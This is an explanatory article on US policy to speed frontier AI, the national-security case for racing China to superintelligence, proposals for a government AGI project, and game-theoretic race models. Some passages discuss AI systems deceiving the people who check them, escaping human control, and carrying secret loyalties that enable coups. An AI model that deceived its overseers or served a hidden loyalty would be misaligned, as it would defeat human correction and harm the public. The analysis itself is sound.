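# Government acceleration of frontier AI and the national-security case for racing to superintelligence

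## How governments speed AI up, and why they treat it as a security matter

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time and, by extension, to the few companies that build them. Governments can speed up or slow down the arrival of these models. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, has done both since the early 2020s, and its officials have come to defend both on grounds of national security. In this view, AI progress is a contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, and the slower side will end up unsafe. Some who hold this view want the state to push for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, before anyone else can build it. Critics think the haste is itself dangerous because the winner might be unable to control what it built.

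### The terms

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued by President Joe Biden's White House, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition is relative, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying as better ones appear.

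Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that goes beyond that level. There is no agreed test for either, so two officials who both expect "AGI soon" may expect quite different things. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run models. Governments care about it because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which they can count, supply or withhold.

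Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists evading human oversight through deception among the abilities that make a model a serious risk. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the opposite condition, "controllability", as people's ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

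Since 29 September 2026, US agencies have had to call all AI "Super Intelligence", but the legal definition has not changed, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, including a bank's fraud filter. A federal document on "Super Intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence.

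### What the Biden White House expected

Ben Buchanan worked in the White House from 2021 to January 2025, ending as special adviser on AI. In a late-2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he described a small group of officials who arrived in 2021 believing, though they could not yet prove it, that AI would matter for hacking and for competition with China, and that it would keep improving as developers gave it more compute. They based this on a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which quantified the link between compute and performance, and on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released the same year. The group's main achievement was the export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from advanced AI chips a month before ChatGPT came out.

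Officials justified the controls by what the chips could already do for nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, and Buchanan says the controls did not depend on a belief in AGI. But by March 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, would probably arrive before the end of the decade. In Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025), he spoke of security uses that "I want the United States to have before China does, full stop". He is judging his own forecasts here, and he now advises AI companies, including Anthropic. But the dates support his main point, since the White House acted on compute before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

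Buchanan and his colleagues also worked on the 2024 memorandum known as NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October. It set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build international rules. The White House argued that recent advances had come mostly from outside government, and that the forces behind them (better algorithms, more efficient chips, more investment and more data) showed little sign of weakening. It warned that competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more than American developers could match without government help. It concluded that the government must act with "responsible speed" or risk losing ground.

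Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the public text. Biden's staff wrote that models would keep becoming more powerful, without naming an end point, and they called for nothing close to the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission proposed the following month.

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, which aims for "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. But Horowitz, who wrote *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* with Nguyen, a fellow former official, finds "more continuity than change". Horowitz seems right about the military's own use of AI, since Biden had also wanted faster purchasing and a human chain of command. Testing changed more. Under Biden a civilian body tested frontier models for the whole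 government, with the companies' consent, whereas NSPM-11 deals with testing the systems that the security agencies themselves use.

### The means

Governments have a fairly short list of tools.

| Means | Effect sought | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Faster | The state pays for research, chips or computing centres, or shares the risk with private investors. |
| Purchasing | Faster | Agencies buy models and computing, which gives companies revenue and a reason to build what agencies want. |
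| Permits for power and data centres | Faster | Officials shorten reviews so that companies can build, and connect to the grid, sooner. |
| Public laboratories and data | Faster | Researchers and companies get to use government supercomputers, scientists and data that they could not buy. |
| Priority orders | Faster | Under the Defense Production Act of 1950 the president can put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct private production. |
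| Removal of rules | Faster | The government repeals requirements, or tries to block those of the states. |
| Testing | Safer or slower | Officials examine a model for dangerous abilities and ask for, or demand, fixes. |
| Export controls | Slower abroad | Companies need permission to send listed goods or technology to certain countries, or may not send them at all. |
| Licences | Slower | A company may not build, release or sell a model until an authority approves. |
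| Purchasing bans | Slower, or more compliant | Agencies refuse or end contracts with a company. |

Biden drew on several of these in NSM-25. He ordered faster permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines, told five parts of the government to invest public money and encourage private investment, and declared the immigration of skilled AI workers a national-security priority. Trump began by removing rules. An order he signed in his first week back in office made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (White House, 2025). The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) later ordered that the Energy Department's resources be joined in one platform for AI-driven science. The administration also reached agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified military networks, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11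 lists as an achievement.

Money may be the least important help governments can give AI companies. Buchanan and Collins, two former officials, point out in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) that private investors already finance AI on a scale that once required a state. Companies cannot supply their own electricity, visas for foreign talent, or defence against foreign spies. Buchanan and Collins cite an estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses, though it added almost no net power between 2005 and 2020. Grid connections and environmental assessments can take years, so if the estimate is right, issuing permits can speed AI up more than giving grants.

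The table simplifies what happens in practice. Export controls restrain a rival but not domestic developers, so they can widen a country's lead without speeding up its own AI development. A government can also speed AI up by not regulating it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which criticizes the whole race framing, lists "regulatory inaction" alongside investment and executive authority as tools both administrations used to push American firms ahead. This fairly describes the effect, but intent is harder to show, because the absence of a law may reflect deliberate policy or merely a divided Congress.

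### The argument for racing

Officials tend to state the conclusion. On the administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". To get from there to the view that the state should hurry towards superintelligence takes four premises:

1. Advanced AI can give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, that is, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
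2. A rival is close behind.
3. Speed decides who gets the advantage.
4. The winner can keep the system under control.

If all four hold, a country that slows down hands dominance to its rival, and speed is a form of protection.

Hacking is the clearest case for the first premise. A state whose AI finds software flaws faster than anyone else's could fix the flaws in its own software and exploit those in everyone else's. The premise fails if defenders gain as much as attackers do. Buchanan thinks they might, after a dangerous transition, once programmers can use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. The premise also fails if the weaker side can respond in other ways. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, asked what a lead in data centres is worth if they lose power or drones fly into them. Buchanan replied that he would never advise a nation to stake its whole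 future on superintelligence, nor to give up preeminence in AI. That position is much weaker than the first premise. Much of the official case for AI likewise shows that AI is important to security, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that it is decisive.

How close China is to the United States depends on the measure. An essay in Foreign Affairs estimates that American firms have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Buchanan and Collins, who nonetheless judged in late 2025 that no Chinese firm could match the best American ones. The second premise would be false if the gap were wide and stable, or if China were not pursuing the same goal. A rival may also keep up by stealing model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model. In that case, each American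 advance also helps the rival, and spending money on security extends the American lead more than spending the same amount on faster development.

Buchanan himself gives the best-known example against the third premise. Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran France in the Second. He divides the AI contest into three parts (building the best models, spreading them through the world, and using them for national security) and thinks a country could win the first and still fall behind. A lead in compute "buys us time", he says, and a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He means time for adoption inside government, but more generally, speed at the frontier decides the outcome only if use follows quickly and latecomers cannot copy.

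Unlike the others, the fourth premise concerns the AI itself rather than the rival. It is false if methods of control do not keep pace with ability, if a model can deceive the people who check it, or if haste leaves too little time for checking. Buchanan and Collins concede that although an American lead can stop authoritarian states from using AI to reshape the world order, it cannot stop a powerful system in well-meaning hands from doing something its creators never intended. A government could also win the race and find that a company controls the technology. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States is a large customer for systems that others designed, that it could not build for itself and that it would struggle to give up.

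The second premise makes the fourth less likely to hold, because the closer the rival, the less time the leader has to make sure it can control its own system. If the fourth is false, the first makes matters worse, since the uncontrolled system would be powerful enough to dominate everyone. One can also accept that the rival is close and still reject the conclusion. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* for "managed competition", in which the two countries compete hard but keep enough guardrails to avoid a conflict.

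### How leaders learn of a jump in capability

A president cannot personally check whether any of this is true on a given day, and relies on information that comes mostly through four channels.

Company briefings are the earliest and most detailed source, because developers know what their unreleased models can do, but companies also have the strongest interest in what officials conclude. A company can benefit from alarming officials about China if it wants electricity, contracts or lighter rules, and from reassuring them about its own models if it fears regulation. The 50-gigawatt estimate, for example, came from Anthropic, which would use some of that electricity and which Buchanan advises, as he discloses in the article. The estimate may well be correct, but officials need their own expertise to check such claims, and Buchanan and Collins say the government knows "worryingly little" about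 the technology.

Under NSM-25, intelligence agencies were to concentrate on foreign threats to the American AI sector, such as espionage. In NSPM-11, the White House told them to give priority to foreign AI technology itself, along with its uses and the policies around it. A report of theft shows that a rival wants something, but it is little evidence of what the rival can build. Secrecy can hide a breakthrough or make a bluff more believable. Analysts also have to understand what they collect, an ability Buchanan called "nascent" in late 2025. He said it had improved during his four years, but he feared that departures were now making it worse.

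Government tests come closest to direct evidence. In NSM-25, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful behaviour without human direction. The Energy Department was to finish a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after changes that might bring out more ability. This was sensible because failing to find an ability in a test doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Since testing is voluntary, companies also choose which models to submit and may withhold their strongest. Results could also be slow to reach the president. The institute's first summary was due after 270 days, in July 2025, and the requirement to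 send one every year ended when Trump later rescinded NSM-25.

The press reaches leaders who don't read technical reports. Buchanan credits a 2023 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose with bringing AI to a new, non-technical audience, though the chip controls were already in force by then. Reporters see what companies release or employees leak, and a strange conversation with a chatbot makes a better story than a steady rise in test scores. Coverage can therefore lag behind a real jump or exaggerate a small one. The officials who moved first, in 2021, had relied mainly on published research and a model that outsiders could try, and companies can stop providing either.

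## The proposal for a government project to build AGI

Most of the tools governments use on AI leave private companies in charge of building the models. In 2024, a series of essays by a former OpenAI researcher and a report from a commission that advises Congress on China drew attention to the larger idea of a single national project to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The idea was older. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) had asked how anyone could tell when AGI was close enough for a Manhattan Project-style effort to build it. They argued that a crash programme greatly shortens the work only once researchers understand the problem well enough to have a clear route to the goal. Governments that believe they have reached that point may suddenly lose interest in openness and cooperation.

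### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In June 2024 he published 165 pages on where he thought the technology was going. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, sets out what he expected to follow:

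- **2025–26:** AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and earns large technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
- **2026–27:** The mood in Washington turns sombre. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies.
- **2027–28:** AI agents start to automate software engineering widely. A government project is under way, the leading companies have "voluntarily" merged, and a few hundred researchers have moved to a secure site.
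- **2028–29:** Perhaps a hundred million AI systems automate AI research itself and make a decade's progress in a year. Aschenbrenner calls this the intelligence explosion.
- **2030:** Superintelligence.

The automation of AI research makes the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument urgent. Once AI systems improve AI systems, a lead of a few months can grow into a very large lead in ability, and a spy who copies the model weights at that point captures the whole lead for their own country. Aschenbrenner concludes that no start-up should be in charge when AI research is automated.

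He thinks the army might employ AI researchers directly, but he considers something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more likely, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers that own the computers. He points out that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. He would have the Senate confirm key officials to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president did not know about.

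Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive: the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. His evidence is mostly historical. In late February 2020 officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national output. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 led at first to very little (the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research), but by December 1941 a full effort to build the atomic bomb had begun. The government eventually acted in both cases, so they cannot show how often it doesn't. One reply, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, cites electricity, aerospace and the Internet as counterexamples. A reader answered that those industries had no single hard step that a state could watch and control, whereas the bomb had isotope enrichment and AI has enormous training clusters. That distinction is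 fair, but it shows only that a state could take control of AI, not that it would.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also rejects the claim that a single AGI project is inevitable. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that rising costs will leave fewer developers, but argues that a second company can split the market and still cover its costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. It adds that a government that wants heavy involvement for security reasons can get it through contracts with several companies.

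Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have so far held up better than his political ones. Dubach checked them in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure fulfilled, supported or on track. By then, however, the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no one had used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The verdict is provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Still, the record shows that AI can advance for two years at about the pace Aschenbrenner expected without the state taking over.

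### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to give it annual reports on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (November 2024) opens with a recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and names two specific measures.

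One is broad multiyear authority, and the funding for it, to contract with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies depend mostly on annual funding from Congress, and a company is more likely to build a very large data centre if the government can commit to several years of business. The other is a "DX rating" for items that AI developers need. DX is the highest priority rating for orders under the Defense Production Act, and suppliers must fill DX orders before any others.

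In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the policy analyst Dean Ball worked through what the rating would mean. The government could not seize private property, but it would be first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, for computing capacity in American data centres and for every industrial transformer the project needed. Ball thought this came close to command-and-control power over whatever the government judged necessary to win.

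The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives its evidence in a separate chapter of the same annual report. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) calls the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole. In AI, however, it puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models, with each side holding some advantages in data. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. As evidence of China's effort, it lists the country's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy, and more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment since 2014. It also quotes researchers who found that most of the state funds meant to steer money into such industries fall short of their ambitions.

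This is decent evidence that China wants a strong AI industry and is spending heavily on one, but not that it is racing to AGI. Ball found that the term "AGI" appeared nowhere in the roughly 800-page report outside the recommendation, which read to him like an insertion, possibly a trial balloon. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Lovely looked for support for this claim in the report and found none. He noted that the 2017 plan aimed for a domestic AI industry worth one trillion renminbi by 2030, only a little above ordinary market forecasts. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't pursuing AGI, a question that needs separate evidence. He compared the alleged race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead and the Soviets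 turned out to have four intercontinental missiles.

Lovely also pointed out that the Commission's definition of AGI is inconsistent. It describes systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then says they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equals humans would meet the first part but not the second. This matters for a programme with open-ended funding, because no one could say when it had succeeded.

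Ball's list of unasked questions is mostly practical: who would lead the project, who would choose between the companies' technical approaches, whether the many foreign researchers at these companies could take part, and whether the public would get to use the result. He also doubted the analogy to the Manhattan Project, because AGI might serve armies as electricity and computers do, by improving factories, logistics and planning, and hardly anyone would think a Manhattan Project for electricity sensible.

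Two commissioners gave a fuller defence the following February, in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had relied on industry in the same way. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for warning. The concern had some basis, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised many Americans with a strong model, but the same argument for a crash programme could be made whatever the evidence showed. Asked about loss of control, Kuiken conceded that there were risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese, which doesn't address whether anyone could control AGI.

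### How large a project could be

Aschenbrenner wrote of spending trillions of dollars, but the Commission gave no figure. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the possible scale of such a project. They assumed that the US government would start it, pool private companies' compute, and spend the same share of national output as earlier projects, such as the Manhattan Project, did at their peak. They also assumed political support and did not predict that the project would happen.

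The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of gross domestic product at its peak, which would have been about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA at the height of Apollo took 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger figure, spent every year for three years, and convert it into compute as follows:

- A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, which leaves a factor of 0.8.
- Chips improve by 30 percent a year for the same price, so three yearly purchases buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times what the first one does.
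- Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs.
- The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
- The chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, and using less precise numbers (8 bits in place of 16) doubles the output.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

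With the Manhattan Project's share the answer is half that, about 6 × 10²⁸.

Berg and Ho make another estimate by adding the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion, to what US buyers would purchase anyway if Nvidia's sales stayed on trend. Pooled at the end of 2027, these chips would equal 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho calculate that a 100-day training run on them would use around 3 × 10²⁹ operations, though the speed and precision assumed above give closer to 2 × 10²⁹, which is also their headline estimate. The headline estimate is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model known in mid-2025. On the existing trend, developers would have reached this scale about two years later.

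Such a cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts at a single site, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Berg and Ho get this figure largely by assuming that each year's chips use energy 40 percent more efficiently than the last. A 2025 server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would need about 34 gigawatts even before cooling. If Berg and Ho are right, gas plants already planned for 2027, with a combined capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, could supply the whole project. The plants might cost about $8 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips, and the Defense Production Act could speed up their construction.

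The budget looks less extraordinary beside what companies now spend. Berg and Ho projected that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware even without a national project. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Together, the two companies' forecasts are more than one and a half times the Apollo-sized budget, although some of the money pays for warehouses or for data centres abroad.

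So the government's main contribution would be to make the companies pool their chips, which they can't force each other to do, rather than to provide money. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. But a run that occupied every chip for 100 days would leave none to serve the companies' customers, a loss that the budget doesn't show.

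Berg and Ho mention several things that could make the estimate wrong. A war over Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, might prompt the project and would also cut off its chip supply. Buying on this scale would push up prices. Developers also have to run many smaller experiments before a very large one, and extra money does little to speed these up. And as Levin and Maas note, more compute yields AGI sooner only if scaling up known methods is the way to get there. Ball doubted this in late 2024, when he expected the next generation of models to disappoint. The companies have since invested several hundred billion dollars a year in scaling up, and their models have kept improving quickly.

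### One project or several

The risk of theft is probably the strongest reason to have a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year-long inquiry into how such a project might work, says that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access inside them. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand full-scale Chinese espionage. The defences would include extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centres, and only a government can provide much of this. If a model's weights are stolen anyway, American developers' precautions hardly matter, because the thief decides how to run the copy.

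Forethought's researchers agree that a single project would be harder to steal from. They are less sure that theft would be less likely, since a single national project is a more attractive target and might draw serious attacks earlier. It could also grow so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than several companies combined. The government could instead secure several companies, or require good security as a condition of staying in business. The researchers admit they are not experts on this. If the state could protect one project properly but not three or four, the case for merging would be much stronger.

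A merger would also stop American companies from racing one another. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, such as by delaying a training run for three months when test results look ambiguous. A company that does this alone may be overtaken by a domestic rival, but a merged project would have none. Having fewer independent developers would also lower the chance that a careless one builds a system nobody can control, which the caution of the others would not prevent.

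Forethought counters that regulation could slow all the companies together, and that competition does some good. Companies look for faults in rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products when customers want them and can recognize them, though customers often can't, so this last incentive may be weak. Rivals' scrutiny would be harder to replace. A single project would probably settle on a few methods for controlling its systems, and if those were flawed, hardly anyone outside would have the models or the skill to find out.

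Whether a merger would lengthen the American lead over China is much less clear. Pooling compute should speed up the United States, and a longer lead would give it more time to pause later, so going faster now could in principle make the race less dangerous. But Forethought expects China to respond by pooling its own resources and trying harder to steal American ones. China might also blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the Americans down. Ball quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and "centralize the chips like crazy" if it chose to. On that view, China might well win a contest between state projects.

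Politics could also prevent the leader from using its lead to pause. A government that sets up a project to beat China will struggle to justify stopping it for three months, even with time to spare. The Commission's description of the programme as "dedicated to racing" is hard to reconcile with a pause. Some critics go further and argue that such a race is self-defeating.

The deepest disagreement is about who should control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner finds it absurd that a chief executive might command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and he thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government. He argues that elections, courts and a professional army have kept American state power in check for centuries, and he relies partly on generals to refuse illegal orders. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed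 the first time they were tested".

Forethought's later *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) casts doubt on that safeguard. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do these jobs, a leader may be able to have them built to obey one person, which would remove the check that Aschenbrenner counts on. This could happen under any arrangement, and the leader could be a company executive or a head of state. But the paper argues that a single project makes it more likely, for three reasons.

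AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public while working for whoever shaped their training. Developers of similar ability could audit one another's systems for this, but a sole project would know far more than any outside auditor, and the AI systems it used for its own audits might also be compromised. A single project would also have little commercial reason to share its best models, so only a few people might have access to superhuman skill in hacking, strategy or weapons design. The army and the civil service would both depend on one supplier, so a hidden flaw in its models would affect both at the same time.

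Secrecy makes all of this harder to detect. The measures that protect a project from Chinese spies, such as isolation, vetting and limits on what staff may say, also keep out journalists, academics and most members of Congress. Aschenbrenner's proposal for Senate confirmation would help with appointments, but senators could not judge the AI systems without experts independent of the project.

Forethought's researchers conclude that merging is probably a bad idea because it concentrates power, though they stress how unsure they are. The conclusion depends heavily on how one weighs that danger against the danger of AI escaping human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. A reader who thinks it far higher could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one cautious project. They also think the difference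 between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

### Designs in between

"Soft nationalisation" is a common name for the middle ground, in which the state gains control over AI companies through contracts, security rules and oversight, without owning them. Cheng and Katzke of Convergence Analysis surveyed the possible degrees of government involvement under that title in 2024. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would be at the strong end. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a weaker version. Companies with security clearance could carry out the most dangerous research under government rules, and every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to disclose work of medium or high risk.

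Forethought has sketched designs that try to keep the benefits of a merger without creating a monopoly. A central body could do only the initial training and safety tests, then license private companies to adapt the models and sell access to them. Alternatively, several companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A third design would require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, which would cap its lead.

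These plans partly conflict. Sharing weights with more companies limits anyone's monopoly, but it also gives spies more places to steal them from, and preventing theft was the main reason for a central project. Forethought recommends that any central project be overseen by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries, and that no party or person be allowed to use the AI for political gain. It also recommends possibly requiring the legislature to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders. Its researchers doubt that such rules would be as robust as competition, because a government can repeal rules that become inconvenient.

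The project could also be international. Aschenbrenner suggests a pact among democracies, similar to the Quebec Agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines an international project at length, and one of its papers, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought published the series as work in progress and does not plan to develop most of it further.

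### Nationalisation in 2026

The Trump administration has not created the kind of project the Commission wanted. Its Energy Department has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, but the department's Genesis Mission leaves the AI companies separate. The 2026 discussion of public ownership arose separately, from the question of who should profit from AI.

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out. Such a fund would give the public some of the profits, but a minority shareholder does not direct research, secure the model weights or decide when to pause. It would therefore do little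 for Aschenbrenner's or the Commission's aims. It might even work against caution, because the government would profit from sales of the models whose safety its officials judge before release.

People who rarely agree criticised the idea. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who favours free markets, wrote that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership from people who say the technology is too powerful to leave alone. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked Republicans for accepting federal stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

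In October, a demand for outright nationalisation came from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives were at stake. Aschenbrenner had used almost the same comparison two years earlier to argue for a government project to win the race to superintelligence. Ackerman saw the companies' owners as the danger and did not argue for reaching superintelligence first.

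## What racing does to safety

Aschenbrenner wanted the leading AI project to use part of its lead for safety work. How much of the lead it could use this way depends on how long the lead is and how strongly the project wants to avoid losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this choice with a small mathematical model that later work on AI races has often extended or disputed.

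### The race model

Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

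Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. It would then win and avoid disaster with a probability just below s − Δ, which is roughly what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

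s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, when s > Δ/e.

A leader that wants to stay in front can afford safety of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s:

| Lead (Δ) | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |

A lead of 0.1 is small, equal to a tenth of the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

Supporters of racing can cite this result to argue that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. Opponents can answer that doubling the enmity halves the safety that a given lead provides. If a crash programme lengthened the lead from 0.1 to 0.15 but alarmed the rival so much that enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 80 to 85 percent. Racing makes the outcome safer only if the lead grows by a larger factor than the enmity does.

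Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that enmity (e) can be high not only because rivals dislike each other but also because the technology would do the loser great harm. So anyone who argues that superintelligence will let the winner dominate everyone else is also arguing that e is close to 1, where a lead adds the least safety. President Trump, who refused in September 2026 to slow AI down, has made the same claim about the winner: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

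The percentages depend on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and are not forecasts. If such a team had only a one-in-five chance of causing one, the risk could never exceed 20 percent. But the follower would then have less to fear from cutting corners, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 could maintain only half as much safety as before. The model also takes capabilities as given, so a government cannot use it to judge whether a crash programme would lengthen its lead or merely provoke its rival into starting one.

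A longer lead may not be safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the follower gives up once overtaking becomes too dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between states, examines when a country that is behind will use a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, that country waits until it has caught up, but if they are bitter enemies, a wider gap can raise the risk. This is a problem for the view that the United States should get as far ahead of China as it can, because people who hold that view usually also describe the rivalry as bitter.

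### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In one, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, everyone knows everything, as in the table above. They averaged the risk over capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less on cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks:

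| Setting | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
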